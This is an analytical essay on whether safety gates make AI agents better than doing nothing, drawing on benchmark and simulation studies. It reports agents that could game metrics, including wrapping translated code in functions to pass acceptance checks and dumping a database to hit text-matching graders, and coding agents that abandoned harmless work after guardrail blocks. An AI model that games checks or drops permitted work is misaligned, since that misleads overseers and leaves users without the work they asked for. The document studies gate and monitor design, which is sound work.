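Other benchmarks also give credit for empty work. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the tasks. Some of those tasks have no valid answer, and the language model that judges the replies accepts an empty reply. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads and cleans trade records. They found that a submission with no records, but with tidy metadata and a tidy log, scored 0.648 out of 1.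 This is not quite an empty run, since it still requires producing the metadata and log.

These scores have different causes and need different repairs. On τ-bench, the scoring program works as intended. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues replayed a successful retail run with one corrupted database change, its score fell from 1 to 0. Doing nothing passes some tasks because of how the tasks were chosen, so a benchmark designer could require the agent to tell the customer why the request fails. On ComtradeBench, the scoring was at fault because it checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct records. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed the scoring to compare submissions directly with the true records, so an empty submission now scores 0.

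A useless policy can score higher than an empty run. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some tasks only check whether certain text appears anywhere in the agent's replies.

Few benchmark designers publish a score of this kind. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, nine had no published results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a set of research questions, and its trivial agent was a search engine rather than an agent that did nothing.

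### Where agents stand

Zhu and colleagues compare the 38% with the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so that agent's net value on the airline tasks was −3 points. A three-point gap on 50 tasks could easily be chance, so this doesn't prove that the agent was worse than doing nothing, but there is no sign that it was better.

Doing nothing compares even more favourably on measures of consistency. An empty run gives the same result every time, so its pass^k (the chance that k runs of a task all succeed) is 38% for every k. An agent that succeeds on each task with a probability of 80%, independently from run to run, has a pass^5 of

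0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

This agent passes more than twice as many single runs as the null policy, but it is less likely to pass a task five times in a row.

The null score also helps in reading larger leaderboards. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on the original airline tasks. If they kept the original scoring, any agent that scored below 38% did worse than one that never replied. They left out the results of one agent design because test data had leaked into it, and such a leak would make an agent look better than inaction when it was not. In the logs they also found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. A run like that and a run where the agent does nothing can both count as failures, but only the first costs the customer money. On a count of wrong charges, the null policy would score zero, the best possible result.

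Newer models do much better, but many of their results come from other versions of the tasks, to which the 38% does not apply. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents on the cleaned airline set, with success rates from 32.1% to 83.1%. This set keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, and its null score depends on how many of the 19 free tasks are among them. If the goal states have not changed, the possible range is

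0/26 = 0% to 19/26 ≈ 73%.

Only four of the 13 agents score above 73%, one of them by less than a percentage point. The other nine may well also beat doing nothing, but checking this would require counting the tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing.

The gate studies from 2026 have the same problem. Most of them use the revised tasks of τ²-bench, for which there appears to be no published null score, so readers cannot tell from the gated scores whether the agents did better than doing nothing. For example, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised gpt-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0% on the airline tasks. If the null score were still 38%, the gates would have raised the agent from below that score to slightly above it. If the null score were 45%, even the gated agent would score below it. A four-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tested in the same domain had success rates between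 42.5% and 50.0%, which are just as hard to compare with doing nothing.

There is less doubt that the strongest models beat doing nothing. Sierra puts frontier models above 80% on its corrected tasks, and the null score would have had to more than double to match that. For weaker models, the comparison needs the null score on the corrected tasks, which is easy to get. In the airline and retail domains, a short script could count the tasks that require neither a database change nor giving the user any information, without calling a model. In the telecom domain, it would be safer to run the null policy.

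### The degenerate-agent check

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn the comparison with doing nothing into a rule for choosing metrics. Before trusting any summary figure, they score an agent that does nothing and see whether it wins. They accept a metric f as a headline result only if

f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), with ε > 0.

The null agent here might give an empty answer, make no tool calls or write an empty database migration. Moving the first term to the right-hand side shows that the rule requires the reference agent to have a net value of at least ε.

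Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM arrived at the rule after a failure in their own work. They had built an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and one of their metrics was the share of translated code that PostgreSQL accepted. But PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, so an agent could raise its score by wrapping statements in functions. About 78% of the acceptances turned out to be no evidence that the translated code worked.

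Their other metric compared what the original code and the translation printed when they ran. If neither printed anything, the similarity was 1.0. The original code printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units the team selected, so an empty translation would average at least 0.55 on those 20. By then, an empty migration outscored the agent on every headline metric the team had published. On the 20 units, the agent produced no non-trivial exact match with Oracle's behaviour until the fifth correction to its prompt.

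Grynets and colleagues also apply the rule to automatic tuning. A program that keeps adjusting an agent's prompt to raise a metric that fails the check may lead the agent to do less. In their case, tuning for acceptance would have led the agent to hide its statements inside functions.

Whether a metric passes the check depends on the reference agent. On the original airline tasks, the success rate fails if the reference is the GPT-4o agent, which scores 35%, and passes if it is an agent that scores 60%. Both cases include the 19 free tasks, so a pass does not mean that the metric is sound. The result also depends on the size of ε, which Grynets and colleagues require only to be positive. A sensible minimum would be the agent's own variation between runs, since an empty run in a frozen simulation does not vary.

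A failed check can mean either that the metric is flawed or that the agent was not worth running. Grynets and colleagues blame the metric, and for the migration they are clearly right, because a company that wants its database moved gains nothing from an empty one. But if a trading agent ends the year with less money than it would have had by leaving its holdings alone, the fault lies with the agent, since money is a reasonable measure of trading. To tell which explanation applies, someone has to look at what the null agent earned its points for and ask whether the user would have been content with that result.

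### Objections to the null arm

Doing nothing scores zero by definition on some measures, but on others its score has to be measured. An agent that starts in cash and never trades makes no profit, and an agent that never acts has no harmful actions to count. But a success rate measures the state of the world at the end of the run. That state can be right without any help from the agent, as it is on 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or very bad, as in an outage that nobody repairs. Defining the result as the improvement over doing nothing would make the score of doing nothing zero, but calculating that improvement would still require the original score of doing nothing.

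The null policy is trivial to build and takes almost no resources to run, which is mostly an advantage. How easy it is to beat depends on the tasks. Its score of 4% to 6% on τ-bench's retail tasks is far below that of any useful agent, so a careful report needs only a sentence on it there, but a well-known model failed to beat it on the airline tasks.

Doing nothing is a relevant comparison even though nobody would deploy the empty run. Companies choose the existing process whenever they decide against an agent, so it is a real option and often the current one. A company can also end up close to the empty run by accident if its gate is too strict. On the original airline tasks, a gate that blocked every change to the database would leave the initial state in place, so the agent would pass at least the same 19 tasks, provided that each run still ended properly. An agent that scored 30% without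 a gate would then gain at least eight points with this one.

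## What the two comparisons show together

A gate can improve an agent and still leave it no better than doing nothing, because the gate effect depends on the actions the gate blocks, while the gated agent's net value depends on the actions the gate allows.

### When the actions are independent

Suppose an agent proposes a list of actions, and each has a value v relative to doing nothing, in money or some other common unit. (Putting such values on harms is often hard, but assume for now that someone has done it.) Suppose also that the actions are independent, so that blocking one changes neither the value of the others nor what the agent proposes next. A blocked action then contributes nothing. This gives

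ungated net value = sum of v over all actions

gated net value = sum of v over the allowed actions

and subtracting the first line from the second leaves

gate effect = −(sum of v over the blocked actions).

Economists use the same arithmetic to decide who should receive a treatment. In *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (2022), the welfare of a population is

Σ p × (μ + δ × θ),

where p is a group's share of the population, μ is its average outcome without treatment, θ is the effect of treatment, and δ is 1 if the group gets the treatment and 0 if not. For a gate, actions take the place of groups and allowing takes the place of treating. Subtracting the untreated outcome leaves only the effects on those treated, just as the gated net value contains only the allowed actions. The best rule treats the groups with a positive θ and no others. Nobody can follow it exactly, because θ has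 to be estimated, and a gate likewise has to judge an action before anyone has seen its result.

Take an agent that proposes ten actions, worth +3, +2, +1, +1, −1, −1, −2, −4, −5 and −6. Without a gate, its net value is −12. A gate blocks the −6, the −5 and the +3, which sorts the total value as follows:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Useful actions | +3 | +4 |
| Harmful actions | −11 | −8 |

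The blocked column adds up to −8, so the gate effect is +8. The allowed column adds up to −4, which is the gated agent's net value. The gate stopped the two worst actions and removed two thirds of the loss, but the agent still should not run.

A perfect gate would have allowed only the four useful actions, for a net value of +7. The real gate falls 11 short of that, 8 because of its misses and 3 because of its false block. Correcting the false block alone would raise the gate effect to 11, but the gated agent would still have a net value of −1. If the gate also blocked the action worth −4, the gated agent would have a net value of +3 and be worth running.

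The opposite can happen with a better agent. If an agent's proposals are worth +3, +2, +1, +1 and −1, its ungated net value is +6. A gate that blocks only the +3 has an effect of −3, but the gated agent is still worth 3 more than doing nothing.

### The six orderings

Whatever the actions are like, it is true by definition that

gated net value = ungated net value + gate effect.

Any two of these numbers therefore determine the third. If the ungated agent is better than doing nothing and the gate improves its results, the gated agent must also be better than doing nothing. If the ungated agent is worse than doing nothing, the gated agent is better than doing nothing only when the gate's improvement is larger than the ungated agent's shortfall.

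Without ties, the three arms have six possible rankings. Together, the two invented agents above, with ungated net values of −12 and +6, can produce all six, depending on which actions the gate blocks.

| Best to worst | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, ungated, nothing | Five-action agent, gate blocks −1 (7, 6, 0) | Run the agent with the gate |
| Gated, nothing, ungated | Ten-action agent, gate blocks −6, −5, −4 (3, 0, −12) | Run the agent, but only with the gate |
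| Nothing, gated, ungated | Ten-action agent, gate blocks −6, −5, +3 (0, −4, −12) | Don't run the agent, although the gate helps |
| Ungated, gated, nothing | Five-action agent, gate blocks +3 (6, 3, 0) | Run the agent and remove or repair the gate |
| Ungated, nothing, gated | Five-action agent, gate blocks +3, +2, +1, +1 (6, 0, −1) | Run the agent, but not with this gate |
| Nothing, ungated, gated | Ten-action agent, gate blocks +3 (0, −12, −15) | Don't run the agent, and don't reuse the gate |

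Comparing only the gated and ungated agents does not distinguish the first three rows, though one of them is a reason not to run the agent. Comparing the gated agent only with doing nothing can show that the agent is worth running, even if it would do better without the gate.

The gated agent may do best, with doing nothing second and the ungated agent last. In that case, a gate that fails open, like the airline gates, would leave the company with the worst option, an ungated agent. It would be safer to stop the agent whenever the gate stops working.

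Removing a gate because the ungated arm ranked first is riskier than it looks from the table. If the gate exists to prevent a disaster that happens once in ten thousand runs, a test of a few hundred runs will probably include no such disaster and so will show only the gate's drawbacks.

The ranking also depends on the measure. In a simulated trading benchmark, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a mean return of 0.468 with the risk gate off, higher than with it on. A strict limit on position size gave the lowest return, 0.243. Both beat the zero return of an agent that stays in cash, so the ranking on return alone is ungated, gated, nothing. But the strict limit gave the smallest drawdown (the fall in the account's value from a peak), and the market simulator rejected an average of 62.3 orders with the gate off, compared with 22.0 with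 it on. An investor who cares about drawdown could reasonably keep the gate.

### Two orderings in one chemical plant

The ranking of the gated agent, the ungated agent and doing nothing can change with the gate, even when the agent and tasks stay the same. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant in 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. An agent could start spare equipment or change the targets of the plant's controllers. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, when it could make a new decision every five minutes.

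| Arm | Scenarios in which the plant stopped | Saving compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 18 of 20 | – |
| Ungated agent | 9 | $179,000 |
| Gate: second call to the same model as judge | 11 | $135,000 |
| Gate: simulation of the proposed action | 5 | $260,000 |
| Gate: fixed rules | 5 | $259,000 |
| Gate: fixed rules and simulation | 6 | $237,000 |

With the simulation gate or either set of rules, the gated agent does best, followed by the ungated agent and then doing nothing. With the model as judge, the ungated agent does best and the gated agent comes second, still ahead of doing nothing. The gated agent falls behind because the judge let through some actions that preceded a shutdown and rejected others that might have saved the plant. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model on a different decision schedule, showed the same split between rules and judge. With it, the plant stopped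 in 13 scenarios without a gate, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with the judge.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once per scenario, so the two extra stops with the judge could be due to chance. The arms also differ in more than the gate, because the rule-based ones always use a language model for planning and the others may not. The savings add little evidence beyond the stop counts, because each stop carries a fixed charge of $20,000. The ungated agent's nine fewer stops account for $180,000, almost exactly its reported saving.

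As in the outage example, the ungated agent's value depends on the null policy. Here, the null policy is to have no agent, so the automatic controllers and safety systems keep working but nobody responds to the alarms. Compared with a staffed control room, the ungated agent's value could be far below $179,000, or negative.

Unlike most gates, the simulation gate compares proposals with doing nothing. If no proposal fully restores the plant, the gate picks the best one only if its forecast is better than the forecast for no action. If actions were independent and forecasts accurate, such a gate would allow only actions of positive value, so the gated agent could never do worse than the null policy. The forecasts in this experiment came from an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no real operator has an exact copy of their own plant.

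### Where the addition fails

Many actions only make sense together. Suppose an agent moves files to a new disk by copying them and then deleting the originals. The copy is worth −1 because it takes time, and deleting the originals afterwards is worth +4 because it frees space, so the ungated agent's net value is +3. A gate blocks the copy, perhaps because the files are confidential, but allows the deletion. According to the formula, blocking an action worth −1 should have an effect of +1. But if the agent then deletes the only copy of the files, and that loss is worth −100, the real gate effect is −100 − 3 = −103.

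The general result for dependent actions is the performance difference lemma, which goes back to work on dynamic programming in 1960. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it for any two policies. When the two policies are the same agent with and without a gate, it becomes

gate effect = average over ungated runs of Σ (Q after a block − Q after the action),

where the sum runs over the points at which the gate would have fired. Q is the expected result of everything from that point on, with the gate active from the next step. If the actions are independent, everything that follows is the same in both cases, and the difference shrinks to −v. For the file copy, Q is −100 after a block and +3 after the copy, which gives the correct −103. In a simulation, an experimenter could estimate each difference by restoring the state just before the block and continuing from there both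 ways.

Agents that replan break the formula in another way, because something else happens in place of the blocked action. The same is true of gates that substitute an action. If r is the value of whatever replaces a blocked action, and everything else stays the same, then

gate effect = sum of (r − v) over the blocked actions.

In the ten-action example, if each of the three blocks leads to a replacement worth +2, the gate effect rises from 8 to 14 and the gated net value becomes +2, so the agent is worth running. If each replacement is worth −3 instead, the gated net value is −13, slightly worse than without the gate, even though the gate blocked the same actions.

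A replanning agent may also repeat a proposal, so adding up the values of all blocked calls would count some actions several times. When the gate gave no reason for its rejections, the smallest model that Sankar and colleagues tested was blocked 271 times on only 141 distinct actions. When an agent met the missing requirement and then completed the action, the gate had only delayed the action, though sometimes usefully.

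Some agents stop working after a gate blocks an action. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares a coding agent with and without 15 learned guardrails on 100 tasks, each run three times. In 55 of the 300 guarded runs, the agent left harmless work undone because of the intervention, often by giving up on things it could still have done. That loss is part of the gate effect, but counting blocked actions would miss it because the agent never proposed the abandoned work.

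Developers can also cause this loss by ending the run themselves. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests one guard model in two frameworks. One ends the run when it detects an attack, which noticeably reduced completion of legitimate tasks. The other gives the agent feedback and lets it continue, which avoided unsafe calls while keeping more of the useful work.

### A distillation column with all the arms

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compares an ungated agent, a gated agent and two conventional controllers on a single simulated plant. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026.

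A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter liquid leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. In this column, the top product should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the bottom product 1%. The controls are the flow of liquid returned at the top and the flow of vapour boiled up from below. Each flow affects both products, so correcting one product tends to disturb the other.

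A controller adjusts these flows continuously to reach its setpoints, the target compositions. The arms differ in the controller and in who chooses the setpoints:

- C0 uses PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which react to the size and history of the error. The setpoints stay fixed.
- C1 uses model-predictive control (MPC), which plans coordinated moves with a simplified model of the column. The setpoints stay fixed here too.
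- C2 is the ungated agent. Every five minutes, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes new setpoints, which an MPC controller then carries out.
- C3 is the same agent and controller with a gate on the proposals.

The difference between C3 and C2 is the gate effect. C1 is meant to represent doing nothing, which means leaving the existing controller in charge with its setpoints unchanged. All arms use the same scenarios and the same list of random seeds, and each agent condition is run ten times. Because the model gave different outputs even with the same seed, Rosenthal compares the distributions of results instead of pairing runs.

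The measure is the integral of absolute error (IAE), which adds up how far the products are from specification over time. A composition that is off by 0.01 for 60 minutes contributes 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. Lower is better, so the effect of a helpful gate is a negative number.

For each proposal, the gate copies the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate substitutes the last setpoints it accepted. If it has not accepted any yet, the run ends.

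#### The gate contains a drift

The agent's prompt included an instruction to minimise the error but did not make clear that the specification was fixed. At one operating point, where the feed rate was already high, the feed rose by a further 20%. In six of ten ungated runs, the agent took the disturbed compositions as its new targets and kept moving the setpoints to follow them.

| IAE | Ungated agent | Gated agent |
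|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 11.46 | 0.774 |
| Median | 6.40 | about 0.50 |

A second batch of gated runs had a median of 0.486. At another operating point, where five of ten ungated runs drifted, the gate reduced the worst case from 9.48 to 0.604.

Rosenthal compares these results with about 0.38 for MPC, which would make the order doing nothing, the gated agent, then the ungated agent, as in the ten-action example. However, the 0.38 is the 95th percentile of C1's errors over 16 operating points, and the 0.50 is a median at one of the hardest points.

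Another of Rosenthal's tests gives a better baseline. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt, with no gate, stopped the drift. In all ten runs at the first operating point, the agent proposed the original specification every time, and the error was 0.126. An agent that only repeats the existing setpoints changes nothing, so 0.126 should be close to the score of doing nothing in the same conditions. The gated agent's error was almost four times as high, so the instruction helped more than the gate did. From lowest error to highest, the order is still doing nothing, the gated agent, and the ungated agent.

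The gated agent still does worse than doing nothing because the gate compares each proposal with fixed limits, not with leaving the setpoints alone. The early steps of the drift are small, and the 30-minute forecast for each one stays within the limits, so the gate allows them. When it later blocks a proposal, it substitutes the last accepted setpoints, which have already drifted. Most of the harm comes from the sequence of steps, so judging each action separately and adding up the results would miss it. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour. In the first batch, 7 of 48 blocks at the two drifting points stopped the agent's own attempts to return, but this did not happen in the second batch.

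#### At the normal operating point

Rosenthal also tested four disturbances at the column's normal operating point and ran the ungated agent on top of the PID controllers. The agents' figures are medians.

| Disturbance | PID alone (C0) | Agent over PID | MPC alone (C1) | Agent over MPC (C2) | Gated agent (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow +20% | 0.331 | 1.020 | 0.0130 | 0.133 | no blocks |
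| Feed flow −20% | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.0206 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| Feed composition +10% | 0.0180 | 0.139 | 0.0118 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Feed composition −10% | 0.0179 | 0.147 | 0.0056 | 0.0131 | 0.0069 |

If the null policy is PID, the ungated agent over MPC appears to do better than it on all four disturbances, but the improvement comes from MPC. The agent over PID did worse than PID alone every time, so adding this agent to a plant that has only PID controllers would make control worse.

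The comparison with MPC also needs care, because the MPC under the agent seems to have been set up differently from the MPC in C1. On the last three disturbances, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and kept the specification in place. The first proposal was also the specification, so the language model had no influence on these runs, and all ten gave the same error. The gated arm was in effect the null policy, so its errors should have matched C1's, but they differ, in one case by a factor of three.

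The C3 column is therefore the better null score for those three rows. The ungated agent was clearly worse than C3 on two of them and identical on the third, where it had proposed the specification throughout. Its apparent win over C1 on that disturbance was not due to anything the agent did.

#### What the gate blocked

The gate judged 1,839 proposals and blocked 590 of them:

- 318 blocks replaced the agent's proposal with different setpoints.
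- 221 blocks replaced the specification with itself and changed nothing.
- 51 blocks ended the run, because there were no earlier setpoints to fall back on.

Of the 590, 534 occurred because the target purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit. After most disturbances, the controller settled above that limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which the gate counted as a violation whatever the agent had proposed. Rosenthal describes the 318 replacements as corrections of harmful proposals, and at the normal operating point the error did fall. But most of those blocks helped because the agent's proposals were poor, and the gate would have blocked good ones too. Comparing the gate with one that blocks at random would help show how much it mattered which proposals the gate blocked.

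At one operating point with a low feed rate, the ungated agent showed no drift. With the gate on, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, which was the specification. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the safety limit, but has not tested this.

#### Where the agent wins

Over the 16 operating points away from normal, the ungated agent was much worse than MPC at holding the column steady after a disturbance. The 95th percentile of its error was 3.90, compared with 0.38 for MPC, or about 10 times as high. With a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, the agent's error was about 1.7 times as high as MPC's.

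The agent did better than MPC when the column started away from its specification under unusual feed conditions and had to be brought back to it. MPC relies on a simplified model that becomes inaccurate in this situation, while the agent can change its targets along the way. The 95th percentile of the error was 58.55 for the agent and 162.08 for MPC. However, about 416 of the agent's 800 runs in these conditions failed to finish, so the comparison probably reflects mainly the runs that went well. Nemotron-3-Super finished only 33 of 800 runs, too few to confirm the result.

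Rosenthal recommends MPC for steady operation and a gated agent for this kind of replanning, but reports no gated runs of that replanning. If the ungated agent beats MPC there, the gated agent could still rank above both, between them or below both, and in the last case it would be worse than doing nothing. That result could easily occur with this gate, because a column that starts outside the purity limits may fail the forecast at the first proposal, which would end the run.

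## Whether the gate picks the right actions or only reduces activity

When an agent's actions lose money on average, blocking some of them, even at random, will usually improve the result. A positive gate effect therefore doesn't prove that the gate separates good actions from bad ones, because the gate may only be making a bad agent do less.

### The random gate

A random gate, which blocks as often as the real one but by chance, helps to separate these explanations. If the actions are independent and the gate blocks a share b of them, each action goes ahead with probability 1 − b, so on average

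random gate's net value = (1 − b) × ungated net value.

The ten-action agent from the previous section has a net value of −12 without a gate. Its gate blocks three of the ten actions and improves the result by 8. Blocking three actions at random would leave an average of 0.7 × (−12) = −8.4, which is an improvement of 3.6. So 3.6 of the 8 comes from acting less and 4.4 from choosing well. The second part is the selection effect:

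selection effect = gate effect + b × ungated net value

= number of blocks × (average value of all actions − average value of the blocked actions).

In the second form, choosing well means blocking actions that are worse on average than the agent's actions overall. In the example, the three blocked actions average −2.67, while all ten average −1.2. The difference is 1.47 per blocked action, or 4.4 for all three.

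Blocking a good agent's actions at random lowers its net value, so the gate effect understates how well the gate chooses. The five-action agent has a net value of +6, and blocking one of its actions at random reduces that by 1.2 on average. A gate that blocks only the harmful action has a gate effect of +1 but a selection effect of 1 − (−1.2) = 2.2.

The upper limit comes from an oracle gate, which blocks the same number of actions but always the worst ones. Nobody can build one, but an experimenter who knows the value of every action can calculate its result afterwards. For the ten-action agent, it would block the −6, the −5 and the −4, an improvement of 15. The real gate then covers

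(8 − 3.6) / (15 − 3.6) = 39%

of the distance from random to perfect choice.

### Lessons from selective prediction

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. An early version is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed for machines that read printed characters. If an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of an error is greater than c. For example, if having a typist check a character has a tenth of the loss of an error, the threshold is 10%. Similarly, a gate should block an action when its expected value is lower than that of whatever would happen instead.

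Often nobody knows these costs, but researchers can still plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the results at every threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted cases that are errors. Suppose that every harmful action counts as an error, and that the gate in the ten-action example ranks the actions from most to least suspicious as −6, −5, +3, −4, −2, +2, −1, −1, +1, +1. A stricter threshold blocks more actions from the front of this list.

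| Coverage | Risk with the gate | Risk with random blocking | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The random curve is flat because random blocking removes harmful and useful actions at the same rate. The gate's curve mostly falls as coverage shrinks, but it rises each time the gate blocks a useful action.

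The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, the average risk over the ten possible levels of coverage, from 100% down to 10%. This average is 39.6% for the gate, 60% for random blocking and 26.2% for a perfect ranking. One common measure is the gate's excess over the perfect ranking, here 13.4 points. Another is the share of the distance from random to perfect that the gate covers, here 60%.

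These measures have two weaknesses when applied to gates. First, a gate in use has one threshold, so most of the curve describes settings nobody has chosen. Second, the curve counts all errors equally. At 70% coverage, the gate blocks three actions, including the two most harmful ones, so it is 39% of the way from random to perfect by value but only about 17% by number of errors.

### A gate on training runs

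*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) compares its gate with a random gate and an oracle gate. The gate stops training runs early to save computation, not to prevent harmful actions, but the comparison works the same way.

In one experiment, a language model is trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model makes a group of eight attempts at each task, with up to 30 steps per attempt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. After ten steps, the gate compares the eight sequences of actions and stops the group if they are nearly identical. Of 100 groups run to completion, 39 ended with equal scores. The gate would have stopped 21 of the 100, including 17 of those 39.

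A random gate that stopped 20% of groups would lose 12.4% of the learning signal, while the real gate loses 3.3%. The oracle loses none and saves 23.1% of the computation. Zhai and Wang put the saving from the gate's correct stops at 11.3%, about 49% of the oracle's.

That 49% is hard to read as a measure of choice, because this oracle stops all 39 useless groups and the gate stops only 21. A perfect gate limited to 21 stops would get all 21 right, and a random one would get about 8.2 right. By that standard, the gate is (17 − 8.2) / (21 − 8.2) = 69% of the way from random to perfect. (The two savings also appear to count steps differently. If both assumed 20 saved steps per attempt, the gate's share of the oracle's saving would be 17/39, or 44%.)

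When Zhai and Wang ran the gate on 100 tasks, it stopped 20 groups and cut the time spent generating attempts by 13.25%. Stopping any 20 groups after a third of their steps would save about 20% × 2/3 = 13.3%, so a random gate would have saved about as much time. The gate's choices matter for how much learning signal is left.

### A simple rule as a second baseline

A random gate is easy to beat, so a developer also needs to know whether a gate is better than the simplest rule that might work.

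In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements in a simulated kitchen. When the instruction was empty, all six models moved the arm in every one of 200 episodes, and five often completed a task nobody had requested, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The null policy here is to hold still, which is the right result when there is no task.

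Jang and colleagues' gate runs once, at the start of an episode. The model plans its first movements twice, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one. If the two plans differ by no more than the model's usual random variation, the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. The simple rule, which they simulated from episodes they had already run, blocks the robot only when the instruction is empty. The table shows how often each method holds the arm still, with the gate's results for two of the models.

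| Instruction | Simple rule | Gate on GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned) | Gate on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "do something" | 0% | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| "xxx" | 0% | 98.5% | 66.0% |
| A real task | 0% | 1.5% | 22.0% |

Even on π0.5, where Jang and colleagues count the gate as a failure, its blocking is far better than chance. It blocks 69% of these episodes overall, so a random gate that blocked at the same rate would also block 69% of the real tasks. But the gate reduced π0.5's success on real tasks from 96.0% to 73.5%, while the simple rule would have left it unchanged. If an operator confirms every command, so that an empty instruction is the only fault to expect, the simple rule is clearly better for π0.5. With GR00T, the gate reduced success only from 92.5% to 91.5%, a small loss given that it also stops the robot on meaningless text.

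The simple rule does not handle impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Two GR00T models started moving in all 400 such episodes and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of them. Jang and colleagues report that none of the methods they tried solved this problem.

### Trading less or trading better

In trading, the amount of activity is easy to measure. An agent can lose less in a falling market by picking better stocks or by holding fewer.

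In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, the agent returned an average of 46.5% over 30 simulated markets with its risk gate off and 40.6% with it on. The null policy, which buys equal amounts of every asset and holds them, returned an average of 26.9%. The gate limits each position, by default to 35% of the portfolio. The agent in this comparison follows fixed rules based on price trends and news signals, without a language model.

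The study also covers real prices for the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether in four overlapping periods.

| Period | Buy and hold | Ungated agent | Gated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | −34.2% | −35.1% | −15.9% |
| 2022–2024 | +46.4% | +43.9% | +15.1% |
| 2023–2025 | +60.7% | +53.6% | +34.7% |
| 2024–2026 | +15.4% | +39.5% | +2.1% |

The gate moved the return towards zero in all four periods. This helped in the one period when the agent lost money and hurt in the three when it made money, as we would expect if the gate only reduces activity.

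The Sharpe ratio, which is return divided by its volatility, can also help show whether the gate picks the right actions. Shrinking every position by the same proportion leaves the ratio roughly unchanged, while removing mainly bad positions should raise it. In three simulated markets, the average ratio fell from 7.95 without the gate to 7.88 with a 50% limit, 7.70 with a 35% limit and 7.14 with a 20% limit, so there is no sign that the gate removed mainly bad positions.

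One result suggests that the gate does more than reduce activity. Over the full five years of real prices, the gated agent returned 13.6% and the ungated agent 7.5%, and the gated agent's returns were less volatile. Shrinking a profitable agent's positions would not normally raise its return. The gate may have helped by keeping orders small enough to execute, since the simulator rejected 221 orders from the ungated agent and 62 from the gated one. But this is a single price history, and buying and holding returned 14.3%, slightly more than the gated agent.

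The choice of null policy also affects the random gate. A blocked purchase leaves money in cash, so random blocking moves an agent's result towards that of cash. The (1 − b) formula requires a blocked action to leave the null policy in place, so it does not apply if the null policy is an index fund. For example, an agent that exactly copies the index has a net value of zero against it, but blocking half of its purchases before a 12% rise would leave it about 6 percentage points behind.

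Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents built on six language models in 91 runs across three periods of the US stock market. The passive baselines were a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and an equal-weight portfolio of the 56 stocks in the test. In 2022, the index fund lost 18.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 3.7% in runs with company names hidden. Its net value against the index was +14.9 points, but holding cash would have been better. All six models lost less than the index that year because they kept much of their money in cash.

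To test the agents' stock choices separately, Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the actual average was the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, so the agents' choices were about as good as chance.

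Wang also added risk rules to the prompt, such as holding at least 30% cash in uncertain markets and selling any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price. These rules are not a gate, since the agent could ignore them, but the same split applies. In a pilot with three models, four rules together added 9.0 points to the sum of daily returns. Of this, 4.6 came from the average amount held in stocks, 3.7 from when the agents held more or less, and 1.0 from which stocks they held. (The remaining −0.3 came from trades made at the market's opening.)

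A second study, using only GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the rules with a fixed cash floor, an instruction to keep 30% or 50% of the money in cash at all times. Like a random gate, the floor reduces activity without any judgment about which purchases to avoid. The table gives differences from the ordinary prompt in percentage points. A negative difference in drawdown means a smaller fall from the peak.

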